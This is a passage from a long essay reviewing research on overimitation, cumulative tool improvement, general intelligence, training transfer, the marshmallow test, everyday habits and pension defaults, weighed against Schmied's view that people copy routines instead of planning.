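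Psychologists use the term *overimitation* for copying steps that visibly do nothing towards the goal. Children do it from about 14 months, according to *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy useless actions with a tool more faithfully than preschool children do.

People also overimitate when they don't know anyone is studying them. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. An actor posing as a visitor took a reward out of it, adding some useless actions. Nobody taught the real visitors or pressed them to copy, yet most of the children and adults who watched the actor repeated every useless action.

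The chimpanzees seem the better thinkers here, but animals that learn from others only when they have no solution of their own will rarely pass on an improvement. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (O'Madagain and Tomasello, 2022) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees learned one way to solve a problem and then saw three others solve it differently. They kept to their own method even when the new one would have earned them more, while children switched. Children who copy everything may waste a few seconds on a useless poke, but they avoid leaving out a necessary step, which could mean failing to learn the method at all. Copying everything is therefore a good heuristic for someone who usually knows less than the person they are watching.

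### Why people copy them

One explanation is that children wrongly believe the useless steps help. Derek Lyons and colleagues argued for this in 2007 after trying to stop children aged three to five from copying them. They first taught the children to spot useless steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid to get a toy dinosaur, and praised them for getting it right. The children then watched an adult open unfamiliar puzzle boxes, and copied the useless steps even after an adult had told them not to do anything silly and extra. But they mostly left out a useless action if it involved an object that wasn't connected to the one with the prize. Lyons and colleagues concluded that when children see an adult act on an object deliberately, they automatically take the action to be part of how the object works.

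Researchers have also seen less overimitation when the demonstrator used different tools for the useless step and the useful one. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* suggests that children overimitate more when one tool is used for both steps because they may think that everything the demonstrator does with it is useful.

A second explanation is that people copy useless steps because they think they are part of the proper way to do something. People clink glasses, for example, without believing that it improves the wine. In a 2012 study by the psychologist Ben Kenward, preschool children protested when a puppet left out a useless step. O'Madagain and Tomasello also report that children gave up their own solution for that of three others more often when those others were watching.

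Another possible explanation, and the one nearest to Schmied's view, is that people copy to feel close to the demonstrator or to be liked. This fits the zoo experiment poorly, because the visitors copied a stranger they had no dealings with. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* found that children copied friendly and unfriendly people equally at first, and preferred the friendly people's method only once they knew of more than one solution. Liking someone may therefore affect which known method a child chooses more than whether the child copies at all.

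Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues reviewed 54 studies of overimitation in 2019 and concluded that all these motives contribute. Overimitation varies with the task, the demonstrator and the situation, so it isn't a fixed reflex. It also isn't simply evidence of mindless copying, because a child who wrongly thinks that a poke helps release the reward is still reasoning about causes. But a child who pokes because they think that's how people do it is closer to Schmied's student, who looks at colleges because it's normal to.

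Most of this evidence comes from Western children. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills* reviews four experiments with foraging peoples, with mixed results. Mark Nielsen and colleagues found that San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal children in Australia overimitated as often as preschoolers in Brisbane. But Berl and Hewlett found that Aka children, from a foraging people in Central Africa, overimitated far less than the children of their farming neighbours, the Ngandu, and less than Aka adults. If Aka people copy more faithfully as they grow up, they may partly learn the habit from others. All four experiments used puzzle boxes, so they provide little evidence about how these children learn to hunt or cook.

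### The lamp and the blanket

Other experiments suggest that even babies choose what to copy. In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király had an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead while 14-month-olds watched. Some babies saw her do this with her hands free on the table, while others saw her do it while holding a blanket around her shoulders as if she were cold. When the babies got the lamp, 69% of those who had seen her with free hands used their foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hold the blanket.

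Gergely and colleagues proposed that the babies inferred that an adult with free hands must have had some reason to use her head, whereas an adult whose hands were busy had no choice. In the second case, a baby with free hands could press the lamp by hand. If this is right, people copy with some understanding of goals and obstacles before they can talk.

There are simpler explanations. Babies have to lean on their hands to touch a lamp with their foreheads. When the adult's hands were free, she rested them on the table, so the babies could match her whole posture. They couldn't do this when she was clutching a blanket. In 2011, Markus Paulus and colleagues, including Bekkering himself, varied the position of the adult's hands. The babies used their foreheads when they could match the adult's posture, whether or not she had a good reason for using her head. In 2012, Miriam Beisert and colleagues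 suggested that the blanket had distracted the babies. When the babies had time to get used to it first, the difference between the two conditions disappeared.

A 2005 experiment by Malinda Carpenter and colleagues provides better evidence that babies copy goals. An adult made a toy mouse hop or slide across a mat. When the mouse ended up in a little house, babies aged 12 and 18 months tended to just put it in the house. When there was no house, they more often copied the hopping or sliding. They seem to have copied the movement when it appeared to be the goal, but not when it was only a way to get the mouse into the house. Posture can't explain this, although the house may have distracted them from the movement.

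### A wheel that gets faster

Even if individuals usually have some idea of what they are copying, a tradition might improve without anyone understanding it better. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in Lille in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a sloping one-metre track. Each of its four spokes had a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible arrangements.

Two things make such a wheel faster. Weights close to the hub make it easier to set spinning, and extra weight at the top and on the downhill side gives it a push at the start. The two conflict, because a weight has to sit away from the hub to give that push.

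Seventy students took part in 14 chains of five. Each student chose five arrangements on a computer, and each time an experimenter set up the real wheel and released it. Everyone except the first in each chain could see the last two arrangements their predecessor tried and how fast each was. Students earned more money if their own wheels and the next person's were fast.

After the five attempts, Derex and colleagues measured understanding by showing each student ten pairs of wheels and asking which wheel in each pair would be faster. The wheels differed in how close the weights were to the hub in five pairs and in balance in the other five.

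| | First student | Fifth student |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of last wheel (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Understanding (correct answers out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The highest possible speed was about 154 metres an hour, so the later students closed more than 70% of the gap the first students had left, but their understanding didn't improve.

In 14 more chains, students could also pass on a short written theory. The theories didn't make the wheels improve any faster and had little effect on understanding overall. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both principles. Another 15 read only about keeping the weights near the hub and 17 only about balance, while the rest got nothing useful. Students who had read about one principle did better on questions about it and worse on questions about the other. They also tried fewer kinds of wheel, so they had less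 chance to notice what the theory had left out.

Improvement of this kind doesn't require human reasoning. In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) compares the wheel to an experiment with pairs of homing pigeons. Whenever the experimenters replaced the more experienced bird in a pair with a new one, the new pair kept much of the old route and sometimes improved it. Over several replacements, the routes became more direct than those of pairs that stayed together.

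But the students didn't search blindly, because they had useful intuitions from the start, perhaps from handling objects or from physics lessons. A chain tried at most 25 of the 20,736 arrangements, and the students favoured wheels that were balanced or heavier at the top and on the downhill side. Derex and colleagues say these intuitions surely sped up the improvement. They claim only that a technology can improve without its users coming to understand it better.

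### Technical reasoning

The psychologist François Osiurak thinks this claim still gives understanding too small a role. In *The elephant in the room*, he and Reynaud argue that most explanations of how technology accumulates focus on social skills such as teaching and imitation, and neglect *technical reasoning*. By this they mean people's ability to reason about the physical properties of objects, often without words, and to apply what they learn to new situations.

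When the wheel results came out, Osiurak and his colleagues noticed a possible flaw in the test of understanding. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that students could answer "no difference" for any pair, but this was never correct. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often would have lost up to a third of their marks by choosing it. Someone who guessed between the other two answers would score five out of ten on average, more than the students in Lille did.

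The flaw makes the scores hard to interpret, but it affected the first student in a chain as much as the fifth, so it wouldn't easily hide a large improvement. Osiurak's group built their own wheel and used two new 24-question tests without a "no difference" answer. This time, understanding rose along the chains as the wheels got faster.

*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment in which people received only partial or degraded information about what their predecessors had done. The device still improved, people understood it better, and their solutions became more alike. Osiurak and colleagues take this to mean that people reconstruct a good solution by reasoning, since blind copiers would pass on the gaps in the information. The growing similarity is weak evidence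 for this because, as Derex points out, groups that use trial and error on a problem with one best solution should also reach similar solutions. The rise in understanding is harder to explain if people copy blindly.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran the wheel experiment a third time, with 90 people in Gothenburg. They used the ten pairs from Lille but removed the "no difference" answer. Scores rose only slightly along the chains and were not clearly related to the speed of people's wheels. The researchers also graded the theories that people wrote for their successors. The theories improved up to the fourth person in a chain, and people who wrote better theories tended to have built faster wheels.

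Högberg and colleagues conclude that the picture test measures the wrong thing, because people practise building wheels but are tested on comparing wheels built by someone else. The complaint is reasonable, but their own measure also has a weakness, because everyone after the first person in a chain had read a predecessor's theory and could repeat it without understanding it. Theories and wheels both improved along the chains, so their quality could be correlated even if nobody used a theory to build a better wheel.

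Some people in Gothenburg didn't notice the real wheel at first because they were moving sliders on a screen. Högberg and colleagues doubt that researchers can use such a task to find out much about how people learned to make handheld tools.

The wheels got faster in all three experiments, but the results differ on whether people's understanding also improved. These results give some support to Schmied's claim that cultures can build up effective routines that nobody fully understands. But each attempt gave an exact speed within half a minute, so participants could tell what was worth keeping much more easily than someone copying a career can.

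### What bow makers know

A study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in north-central Tanzania, tested the same question with a tool that people depend on, the bow. Over 95% of Hadza men own one, and boys start making their own as young as three. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Jacob Harris and Brian Wood, working with Robert Boyd, interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps.

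The researchers asked the men to predict how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise. For example, they asked whether the arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow took more strength to draw, or if the undrawn string sat further from the bow. They then compared the answers with what is known from experiments and engineering.

The bow makers understood some of these effects but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Older men didn't understand bows measurably better than younger ones, and no small group of experts knew much more than the rest. Decades of use may teach a man little about any one feature of a bow because he rarely changes that feature alone. Each new bow, for example, also comes from a different piece of wood.

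The interviews measured what the men could predict when asked, which may differ from what they can do. *An empirical comparison of knowledge and skill* found no association among 43 Tsimane' people in Bolivia between knowing how to make an arrow or a bag and making one well, though such a small study could have missed a real connection. Still, a Hadza man who gives the wrong answer about the string might adjust it correctly when he feels how the bow shoots.

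The study therefore counts against the idea that people must fully understand a tool before they can make it or teach others to, but it doesn't show that they copy blindly. Harris says that the two explanations aren't mutually exclusive, and that the makers were more likely to understand some key features of their weapons than others. Planning doesn't require a complete world model either. A bow maker who knows that a stiffer bow shoots faster can use that fact when he needs more speed, even if he doesn't know why the string sits where it does.

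### When conditions change

Someone can follow a copied method without understanding it as long as conditions stay the same. If conditions change slightly and results come quickly, trial and error may still be enough. Derex gives the example of the violin, whose sound holes changed from circles to long f-shapes over several centuries, roughly doubling the power of the air's resonance. The pace of change is consistent with makers copying each other imperfectly and keeping the instruments that sounded stronger.

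Derex distinguishes this kind of improvement from using a new physical effect. Anyone can notice that a bent branch springs back, but a hunter can't use this until someone combines the branch with a string and an arrow. Derex thinks such inventions probably require people to reason about causes and to make sacrifices now for a benefit that may come later. So Derex, who produced the best-known evidence for improvement without understanding, also thinks human technology depends on an ability to pursue long-term goals.

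Changing the material of a familiar tool takes less understanding than this. *Traditional Glue, Adhesive and Poison Used for Composite Weapons by Ju/’hoan San* describes hunters in different villages who make their weapons to much the same design. Yet they have replaced bone arrowheads with metal ones, and some now use plastic pipes as quivers. The first hunter to use a pipe this way presumably knew what a quiver has to do, but the others could have copied him.

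To adapt a method, people also need to know where it applies. O'Madagain and Tomasello imagine someone teaching a novice to gut a fish by squeezing the insides out through a small hole in the neck. The novice can't tell from one demonstration whether this works for every fish or only for this kind. The teacher can settle it by saying it works for all flatfish. If the teacher also explains why it works, the novice can judge whether it will work on a fish that neither has seen before.

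But an incomplete reason can mislead, as it did the students who inherited half a theory of the wheel. Someone who doesn't know what a step is for can try leaving it out if the result will show soon and a failure would do little harm. The woman with the beef could do this in one evening, but a family preparing manioc couldn't learn that quickly whether a step was safe to skip.

Long plans are more often like the manioc case. Suppose an aspiring doctor is copying her older cousin, who volunteered at a hospital for a summer before applying to medical school, but the hospital stops taking volunteers. If she knows only what her cousin did, she won't know what to do next. She has to work out a replacement from the purpose of the volunteering, so if she knows that the school wants applicants to have spent time with sick people, she can look for work in a care home instead.

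She may be wrong about that, since the school might really have wanted a reference from a doctor. She can ask the admissions office before the summer begins. She could also wait to see which other applicants get in and copy them, as Schmied would expect, but then she would have to apply a year later.

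## Whether skill at reaching goals carries over between domains

Suppose the aspiring doctor copes well when the hospital stops taking volunteers. If she does this with a planning capacity that works for any goal, she should also be better than most people at organising a house move or paying off a debt. If she instead has separate habits for each part of life, we can infer little from her skill with applications about how she handles money. Using a shared capacity in one domain might also strengthen it for all the others, while practising a habit should improve only that habit.

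These predictions are less clear-cut than they seem, because people can learn several separate habits together. A child whose parents budget, keep lists and book trains early can learn all three habits from them, and will seem capable in general without having a general-purpose skill at reaching goals.

### What g is

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single factor explains these correlations. Psychologists call it *g* and calculate it from people's scores on a varied set of tests. A closely related idea is *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems when earlier learning is of little help. Psychologists usually test it by asking people to complete patterns of shapes.

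Because g describes differences between people, it doesn't show how any one mind works. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, point out that one factor can summarise test scores even if the brain has no general intelligence module. Psychologists still disagree about whether g causes the scores, as temperature causes thermometer readings, or only summarises them, as an economic index summarises many figures.

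People with higher g do better on average at school and at work. But teachers and employers set many of the goals there, so this doesn't show that people with higher g are better at reaching goals they set for themselves.

A reader asked Schmied how he would explain the wider success of people with high g. Perhaps their brains run a better general procedure for pursuing goals, or perhaps they are better at picking up subtle patterns and turning them into heuristics. The reader thought that such people could learn from much slower feedback than a game of solitaire provides, but would still learn a lot from others.

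The pattern-learning explanation fits Schmied's view that the human capacity to learn is general. Someone who learns faster in every domain will form better habits in each, and may look like a better planner without planning more. So a correlation between skills can't show whether people have a core of agency.

### Correlations without a single cause

Test scores could also correlate without a single common cause. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) offers one such explanation. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the theory holds that a test question usually requires several mental processes, some useful in many domains and others in only one, and that no process is necessary for every question on every test. In this theory, scores correlate because the tests share some processes, and there is no general ability.

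For example, suppose two tests each use ten processes and share four of them. If each score is the sum of a person's strengths in that test's ten processes, and strength in one process is unrelated to strength in another, the two scores will have a correlation of 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. *What Is IQ?* concludes that IQ resembles the economic index more than the temperature.

Critics of such theories, including the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, object that some very narrow tests measure g well, even though such tests should involve few processes. They also point out that people's scores on repeating digits forwards and backwards are often only modestly correlated, although the two tasks are very similar. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure that these findings are robust.

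Van der Maas and colleagues have a theory of their own, called *mutualism*, in which abilities help each other grow. For instance, a child with a large vocabulary can follow more complicated arguments, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. They adapted equations that ecologists use for species that benefit each other. Once growth has levelled off, the equations reduce to a simple sum:

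level of an ability = its own limit + help from other abilities

Suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each adds 0.2 points to the other for every point of its own level. A child who would reach 10 in vocabulary and 5 in reasoning without this boost will end up with about 11.5 and 7.3. If the two unboosted levels vary equally and independently from child to child, the final levels will still have a correlation of about 0.38. A psychologist who saw only the scores might attribute the correlation to a shared capacity that doesn't exist.

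*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a test of this idea with 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took part twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Mutualism explained the changes better than a theory in which g drives both abilities. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. But both studies were observational, so something else, such as good teaching, might have contributed to both kinds of progress.

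If either theory is right, we can't infer from g that people have a single planning engine. A smaller core could still exist, since the ability to keep a goal in mind could help with many tasks without being necessary for all of them. This is close to the modest reading of the core as a small set of general-purpose procedures.

### Rules people know but don't follow

The neuroscientist John Duncan has a more specific idea of what a shared capacity might do. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (2012), Duncan, Schramm and colleagues taught 88 adults two unfamiliar tasks, each with five rules about which key to press for different pictures. Participants had to describe every rule correctly before starting a task, but on average they pressed the right key only 56% of the time.

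Duncan and colleagues counted a rule as neglected if someone followed it less than 25% of the time, and this happened with 28% of the rules. In about two thirds of these cases, the person could still state the rule correctly afterwards. Earlier experiments had found that people neglect a rule more often when the instructions contain more rules, even if they know they won't need the extra ones.

How well people followed the rules had a correlation of 0.57 with their fluid intelligence, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for four ordinary memory tests, such as repeating a list of digits. Duncan and colleagues propose that any task requires a person to build a mental program that divides the task into parts and brings up the right rule for each. They think fluid intelligence is closely linked to how well people build such programs.

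*A core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, 2021) describes a related experiment by Duncan's group. The researchers presented standard puzzles from fluid intelligence tests already split into parts, which made them trivially easy. A friend who tells a would-be emigrant to get a job offer first and then a visa is splitting up a problem in the same way.

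These results favour a shared capacity over the pattern-learning explanation, because the experimenters told people every rule, leaving little to discover. However, each picture appeared for only two seconds, and people who are slow to apply a rule under time pressure may manage well with a form they have a month to fill in. We also can't tell from these results where the capacity comes from, since people could have learned at school how to split up problems.

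### The multiple-demand network

Duncan links this capacity to the *multiple-demand network*, a set of brain regions that become more active in many kinds of difficult task. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, mapped it using brain scans of 449 people doing three tasks. The tasks were spotting when a picture matched the one shown two places earlier, comparing how pairs of shapes differed, and doing mental arithmetic. They identified a core of ten regions in each half of the brain, surrounded by 17 more that responded less strongly. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* notes that the exact pattern of activity varies somewhat between tasks but overlaps a great deal.

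A region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, so researchers also study people with brain damage. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues compared the test scores of 80 patients with estimates of their scores before the damage. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network tended to have lost more fluid intelligence. The correlation was about −0.30, so damage to the network accounted for roughly 9% of the variation between patients. Damage to language regions had no measurable effect on fluid intelligence, but it did make patients worse at listing words that begin with a given letter.

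The language result bears on Vygotsky's view that people plan by talking to themselves. If inner speech were essential for solving new problems, damage to language regions should have lowered the scores. But Woolgar and colleagues excluded patients with obvious language impairments, in whom such an effect would be easiest to see. They also accept that language may help some abilities develop in childhood, which is mainly what Vygotsky wrote about.

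A larger study did not find the same link between the multiple-demand network and fluid intelligence. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) gave 12 pattern puzzles to 227 patients with brain damage and 165 healthy people. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes 8.1, and patients with frontal damage 7.1. Damage to the right frontal lobe had the largest effect, but the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network did not predict the scores.

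The two studies measured damage differently, which may explain some of their disagreement. Woolgar and colleagues estimated how much of the network a patient had lost. Cipolotti and colleagues calculated what share of the damaged tissue belonged to the network, so a tiny injury entirely inside it would count as more serious than a huge one half inside it. Only 23 of the 176 patients with brain scans had no damage to the network, which left few people for comparison. However, Cipolotti and colleagues also tested the parts of the network separately and found a clear effect for only one, on the right side. Both studies support the view that solving new problems depends on particular brain regions, but it remains uncertain whether the whole network matters.

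### Running errands after brain damage

Completing patterns is also very different from pursuing goals in everyday life. In 1991, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal lobe damage who did well on most standard tests of mental control but had great trouble completing a list of errands on a shopping street. The errands required them to decide for themselves what to do next while following several rules.

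Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, gave lifelike tasks to 32 patients and 30 healthy people. In one task, participants imagined interviewing for a hotel job. They had nine minutes to work on three sorting exercises, such as putting name tags in alphabetical order, which was too little time to finish any of them. They were told to do some of each and divide the time as equally as possible. They could check a clock, but it faced away from them.

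On the hotel task, the time healthy people spent on each job differed from an equal split by a total of 158 seconds on average, compared with 335 for patients. Someone who spent five minutes on one job, three on another and one on the last would be off by 240 seconds. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lower fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.53). But differences in fluid intelligence didn't fully explain why patients did worse on the hotel task, and damage to the network didn't reliably predict who would struggle with it.

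If one capacity governed how well people reach goals, those who did well on the hotel task should also have done well on other lifelike tasks. In another test, people read short stories about everyday situations and answered multiple-choice questions about them, including what someone should do. The correlations between the hotel task and two measures from the stories were −0.08 and 0.15 among healthy people, and 0.23 and 0.31 among patients. The patient group was so small that its correlations could be due to chance.

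Smith and colleagues suggest that lifelike tasks combine so many mental processes that damage almost anywhere in the brain can disrupt them. This favours overlapping processes over a single core. It supports Schmied less directly, since people can use several processes for a task without having copied a routine from anyone. The evidence is limited, because a moderate link could easily go undetected among 32 patients, and one nine-minute test may be a poor measure of how well someone manages their time.

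### What training improves

If people can strengthen a core of agency through use, training on one task should help with others. Psychologists call improvement on tasks similar to the trained one *near transfer*, and improvement on quite different tasks *far transfer*. Several analyses have combined results from many training experiments to measure both.

In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet analysed experiments in which children without learning difficulties practised working-memory tasks. The children improved by 0.46 standard deviations on other memory tasks, but by only 0.12 on other abilities, such as reasoning and mathematics. A child in the middle of her class would overtake about 18% of her classmates with the larger gain and 5% with the smaller one.

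Reka Kassai and colleagues (2019) examined training for children's executive functions, such as resisting impulses and switching between tasks. Training one skill improved that skill by 0.44 standard deviations but improved the untrained ones by only 0.11, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

Chess players have to look ahead, but it isn't clear that chess lessons help children with other tasks. When Sala and Gobet combined 24 studies in 2016, children who had taken chess lessons did about 0.34 standard deviations better in schoolwork and mental tests than children who hadn't. But hardly any of these studies compared chess with another new activity, so the children may have improved because they enjoyed the extra attention. In a large trial in 100 English primary schools, pupils who had learned chess were no better at mathematics a year later than pupils who hadn't.

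These results count against a core that grows stronger whenever people practise something difficult, but not against one that training can't change. Height, for example, helps people play basketball, pick apples and see over crowds, even though practising basketball doesn't make anyone taller. Likewise, people with a fixed planning capacity could improve at chess by learning about chess, without improving at other tasks. Both Schmied and a defender of a fixed core would expect poor transfer.

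The small far transfer in these analyses is also consistent with mutualism. In the vocabulary and reasoning example, one ability raised the other by 0.2 points for every point of its own level. If training raised one ability by 0.46 standard deviations, the other would eventually rise by about 0.09, which is close to the far transfer found. The 0.2 is only an illustration, but van der Maas and colleagues say that their theory requires only weak links and that children's progress in one ability often does little for others.

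None of this training taught people how to plan. A fairer test of a learnable core would teach planning, as some courses for business owners do, and then measure the results in another domain. The school trials of metacognition that Heyes and colleagues cite come closer to this, since the training helped with both reading and mathematics. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) estimate that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points, so years of varied lessons can apparently produce a gain that a few weeks of memory games can't. This fits the view that planning is a learned skill, but schools also teach many separate skills that help with IQ tests, so the gain needn't come from a stronger core.

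### Waiting for a marshmallow

Psychologists have often treated the ability to wait for a better reward as a general strength. In the best-known test, an adult gives a child a marshmallow, promises a second if the child waits without eating the first, and leaves the room. Long-term goals require similar restraint, as when a medical student revises instead of going out.

Children who wait longer tend to do better later, but the test may add little to what their families and early abilities already predict. Tyler Watts and colleagues (2018) followed about 900 children and found that those who had waited longer at age four did better at school at 15. The link shrank by about two thirds after the researchers accounted for the children's families and early abilities.

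If waiting depended on one general capacity, children who are good at waiting for food should also be good at waiting for other things. Kaichi Yanaoka and colleagues (2022) tested this with four- and five-year-olds in Kyoto, Japan, and Boulder, Colorado. Some children could have one marshmallow immediately or two later, while others had the same choice with wrapped presents. The Japanese children waited about three times as long for food as for presents, while the American children waited nearly four times as long for presents as for food.

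Neither group simply had more self-control. Yanaoka and colleagues attribute the difference to the children's habits. Japanese families usually wait to eat until everyone has been served, while American children are used to waiting to open birthday and Christmas presents. Anyone who tested only with marshmallows would have concluded that the Japanese children were better at waiting in general.

This result supports Schmied's view more than any other in the research on training or waiting. The children had learned from the people around them when to wait, and what they had learned about meals didn't carry over to presents. The result doesn't rule out a general capacity for waiting, since a habit can make waiting easier for children who differ in how well they can wait without one. Researchers could test for such a capacity by offering each child several rewards that neither culture has customs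 about and checking whether the same children wait longest every time.

Children also take account of what their group does. Sabine Doebel and Yuko Munakata (2018) assigned children to a group and told some of them that its members had waited for the second marshmallow while members of another group hadn't. These children waited longer than children who had heard the opposite. The experiment supports social learning as an explanation of when people use self-control. But a few sentences about other children can hardly have given them a new ability, so they must already have been able to wait that long.

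Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2013) found an even larger effect when they varied whether children had reason to trust the adult. Before the marshmallow test, an adult twice promised 28 children better art supplies. Half the children got them, and the other half got an apology. Children with the reliable adult then waited about 12 minutes on average for the second marshmallow, and those with the unreliable adult waited about three. Nine of the 14 children in the reliable group lasted the full 15 minutes, compared with one of 14 in the other.

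A child who thinks about consequences should behave like this. Waiting is worthwhile only if:

chance that the adult keeps the promise × value of a second marshmallow > cost of waiting

If the second marshmallow is worth 10 points to a child and the boredom of waiting 15 minutes subtracts 4 points, she should wait when she thinks the adult is more than 40% likely to bring it. Two broken promises could easily lower her estimate below 40%.

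The children might instead have been too disappointed about the art supplies to sit still. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* gives some evidence against this. Three- and four-year-olds waited about 734 seconds on average in the ordinary version of the test. They waited 535 seconds when an adult had broken commitments and things had turned out badly, and 394 seconds when the adult had broken them but things had turned out well. Children were therefore less willing to wait even without a bad outcome.

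Both experiments suggest that children decide whether to wait based on the results they expect, rather than purely out of habit. But a simple heuristic, such as not waiting for people who break their word, would produce the same behaviour, and Schmied allows that people have flexible heuristics for dealing with those around them. To test which explanation is right, researchers could have the unreliable adult leave the second marshmallow in a box that opens by itself after 15 minutes. A child who works out the consequences should wait for the box, while a child who follows the heuristic should eat the first marshmallow.

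## Whether people plan their own lives

Schmied's claim is about long-term choices, such as his example of a school leaver who looks at colleges because it's the normal thing to do. Researchers can't reproduce such choices in a laboratory, but they can ask people what they are doing at various times of day, or change one detail of a decision people already face and see who reacts.

### How much of a day is habit

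Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave American students watches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing and thinking. In the first study, 70 students did this for one day, and in the second, 209 did it for two. The researchers counted an action as a habit if the student did it almost every day and usually in the same place. By this measure, habits made up 35% of the actions in the first study and 43% in the second. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, gave a figure of about 45% for students and for people outside universities.

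Students' minds wandered more during habitual actions. In the first study, they were thinking about something else during 60% of their habitual actions and 29% of their other actions. In the second study, the figures were 51% and 36%.

The measure counts repetition, so it includes actions that aren't habits in the technical sense. A student who walks to the same lecture room every morning would stop going if the university cancelled the course. Her attendance depends on its outcome, but the diary still records it as a habit.

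Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked people directly whether they had started an action out of habit and whether they had intended it. They sent six prompts a day for a week to the phones of 105 people in Britain and Australia. Habit started 65% of the actions, and 76% agreed with what the person intended. University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025) adds that 46% were both, which is enough to work out the rest:

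| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| Started by habit | 46% | 19% |
| Not started by habit | 30% | 5% |

Only about a fifth of what people did was therefore habit without intention. This figure relies on people's own reports, and people are less accurate about how they chose than about what they wanted. Someone who starts making tea without intending to may also decide, when prompted by her phone, that she had meant to.

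Intention and habit can go together because people can carry out a plan by habit. Rebar (2025), in *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, points out that people wouldn't keep up the effort of repeating an action that served no purpose. Wood (2023) describes habits as an important way people reach long-term goals. Suppose a medical student spends 20 minutes in September deciding to revise in the library after dinner, then does so for two hours on 200 evenings, or 400 hours in total. Phone prompts sent at random times would interrupt the habit 1,200 times as often as the planning.

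Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, notes that habits which persist after they stop serving a goal don't reliably show up in people's ordinary lives. If they did, habits would look less like the result of earlier planning.

Diaries can't show whether, in September, a student compared ways of revising or copied the other students in her corridor. Counting the moments people spend planning also can't measure how important planning is, because one decision may determine years of routine. Pension records are more useful because they show the decision itself.

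### Saving for retirement

Many American employers offer a pension account called a 401(k), into which employees pay part of their wages. *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, examines a large company that changed how employees joined its plan. Until 1998, new employees had to sign up. After that, the company enrolled them unless they refused, and invested 3% of their pay in a low-risk fund.

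Among employees who had been there for a similar time, 49% of those under the old rule had joined, compared with 86% of those under the new one. About 61% of those who joined under the new rule kept both the 3% and the fund, a combination that about 1% of earlier members had chosen. After an employee's first year, the company added 50 cents to every dollar they paid in, up to 6% of their pay, so someone earning $40,000 who stayed at 3% gave up $600 a year from the company.

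If most of these employees had worked out how much they needed to save, the company's choice of default would have made little difference. But they may still have had a goal. *The Power of Suggestion* attributes their behaviour partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. Inertia reflects the effort of making a change, and taking the default as advice is a reasonable, if mistaken, response to a lack of information.

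Gabriel Carroll and colleagues (2009) studied a company that helps to separate these explanations. It set no default and required new employees to state within a month whether they wanted to join the pension plan. After three months, the share who had joined was 28 percentage points higher than when the company let people sign up in their own time. Nobody had enrolled these employees or suggested how much to save. Many people seem to have been willing to save but to have put off the form. A person can foresee the benefit of a pension and still keep putting off arranging one.

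Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2012), in *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowdout in Retirement Savings Accounts*, used 41 million observations from Denmark's national records to compare two ways of encouraging people to save. A tax subsidy works only if people respond to it, while an automatic employer contribution goes into the account even if they do nothing.

Suppose a woman has decided to save 10% of her income. Her employer pays 4% into her pension and she saves 6% herself. She then moves to a firm that pays 7%. If she still wants to save 10%, she should cut her own saving to 3%. In Denmark most people didn't make this adjustment, so their total saving rose when they moved to more generous firms.

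Subsidies had the opposite result. Chetty and colleagues found that when the government reduced the subsidy for people in the top tax bracket, they put less into pension accounts and increased their other savings by almost exactly the same amount. Each dollar the government spent on the subsidy had raised total saving by about one cent.

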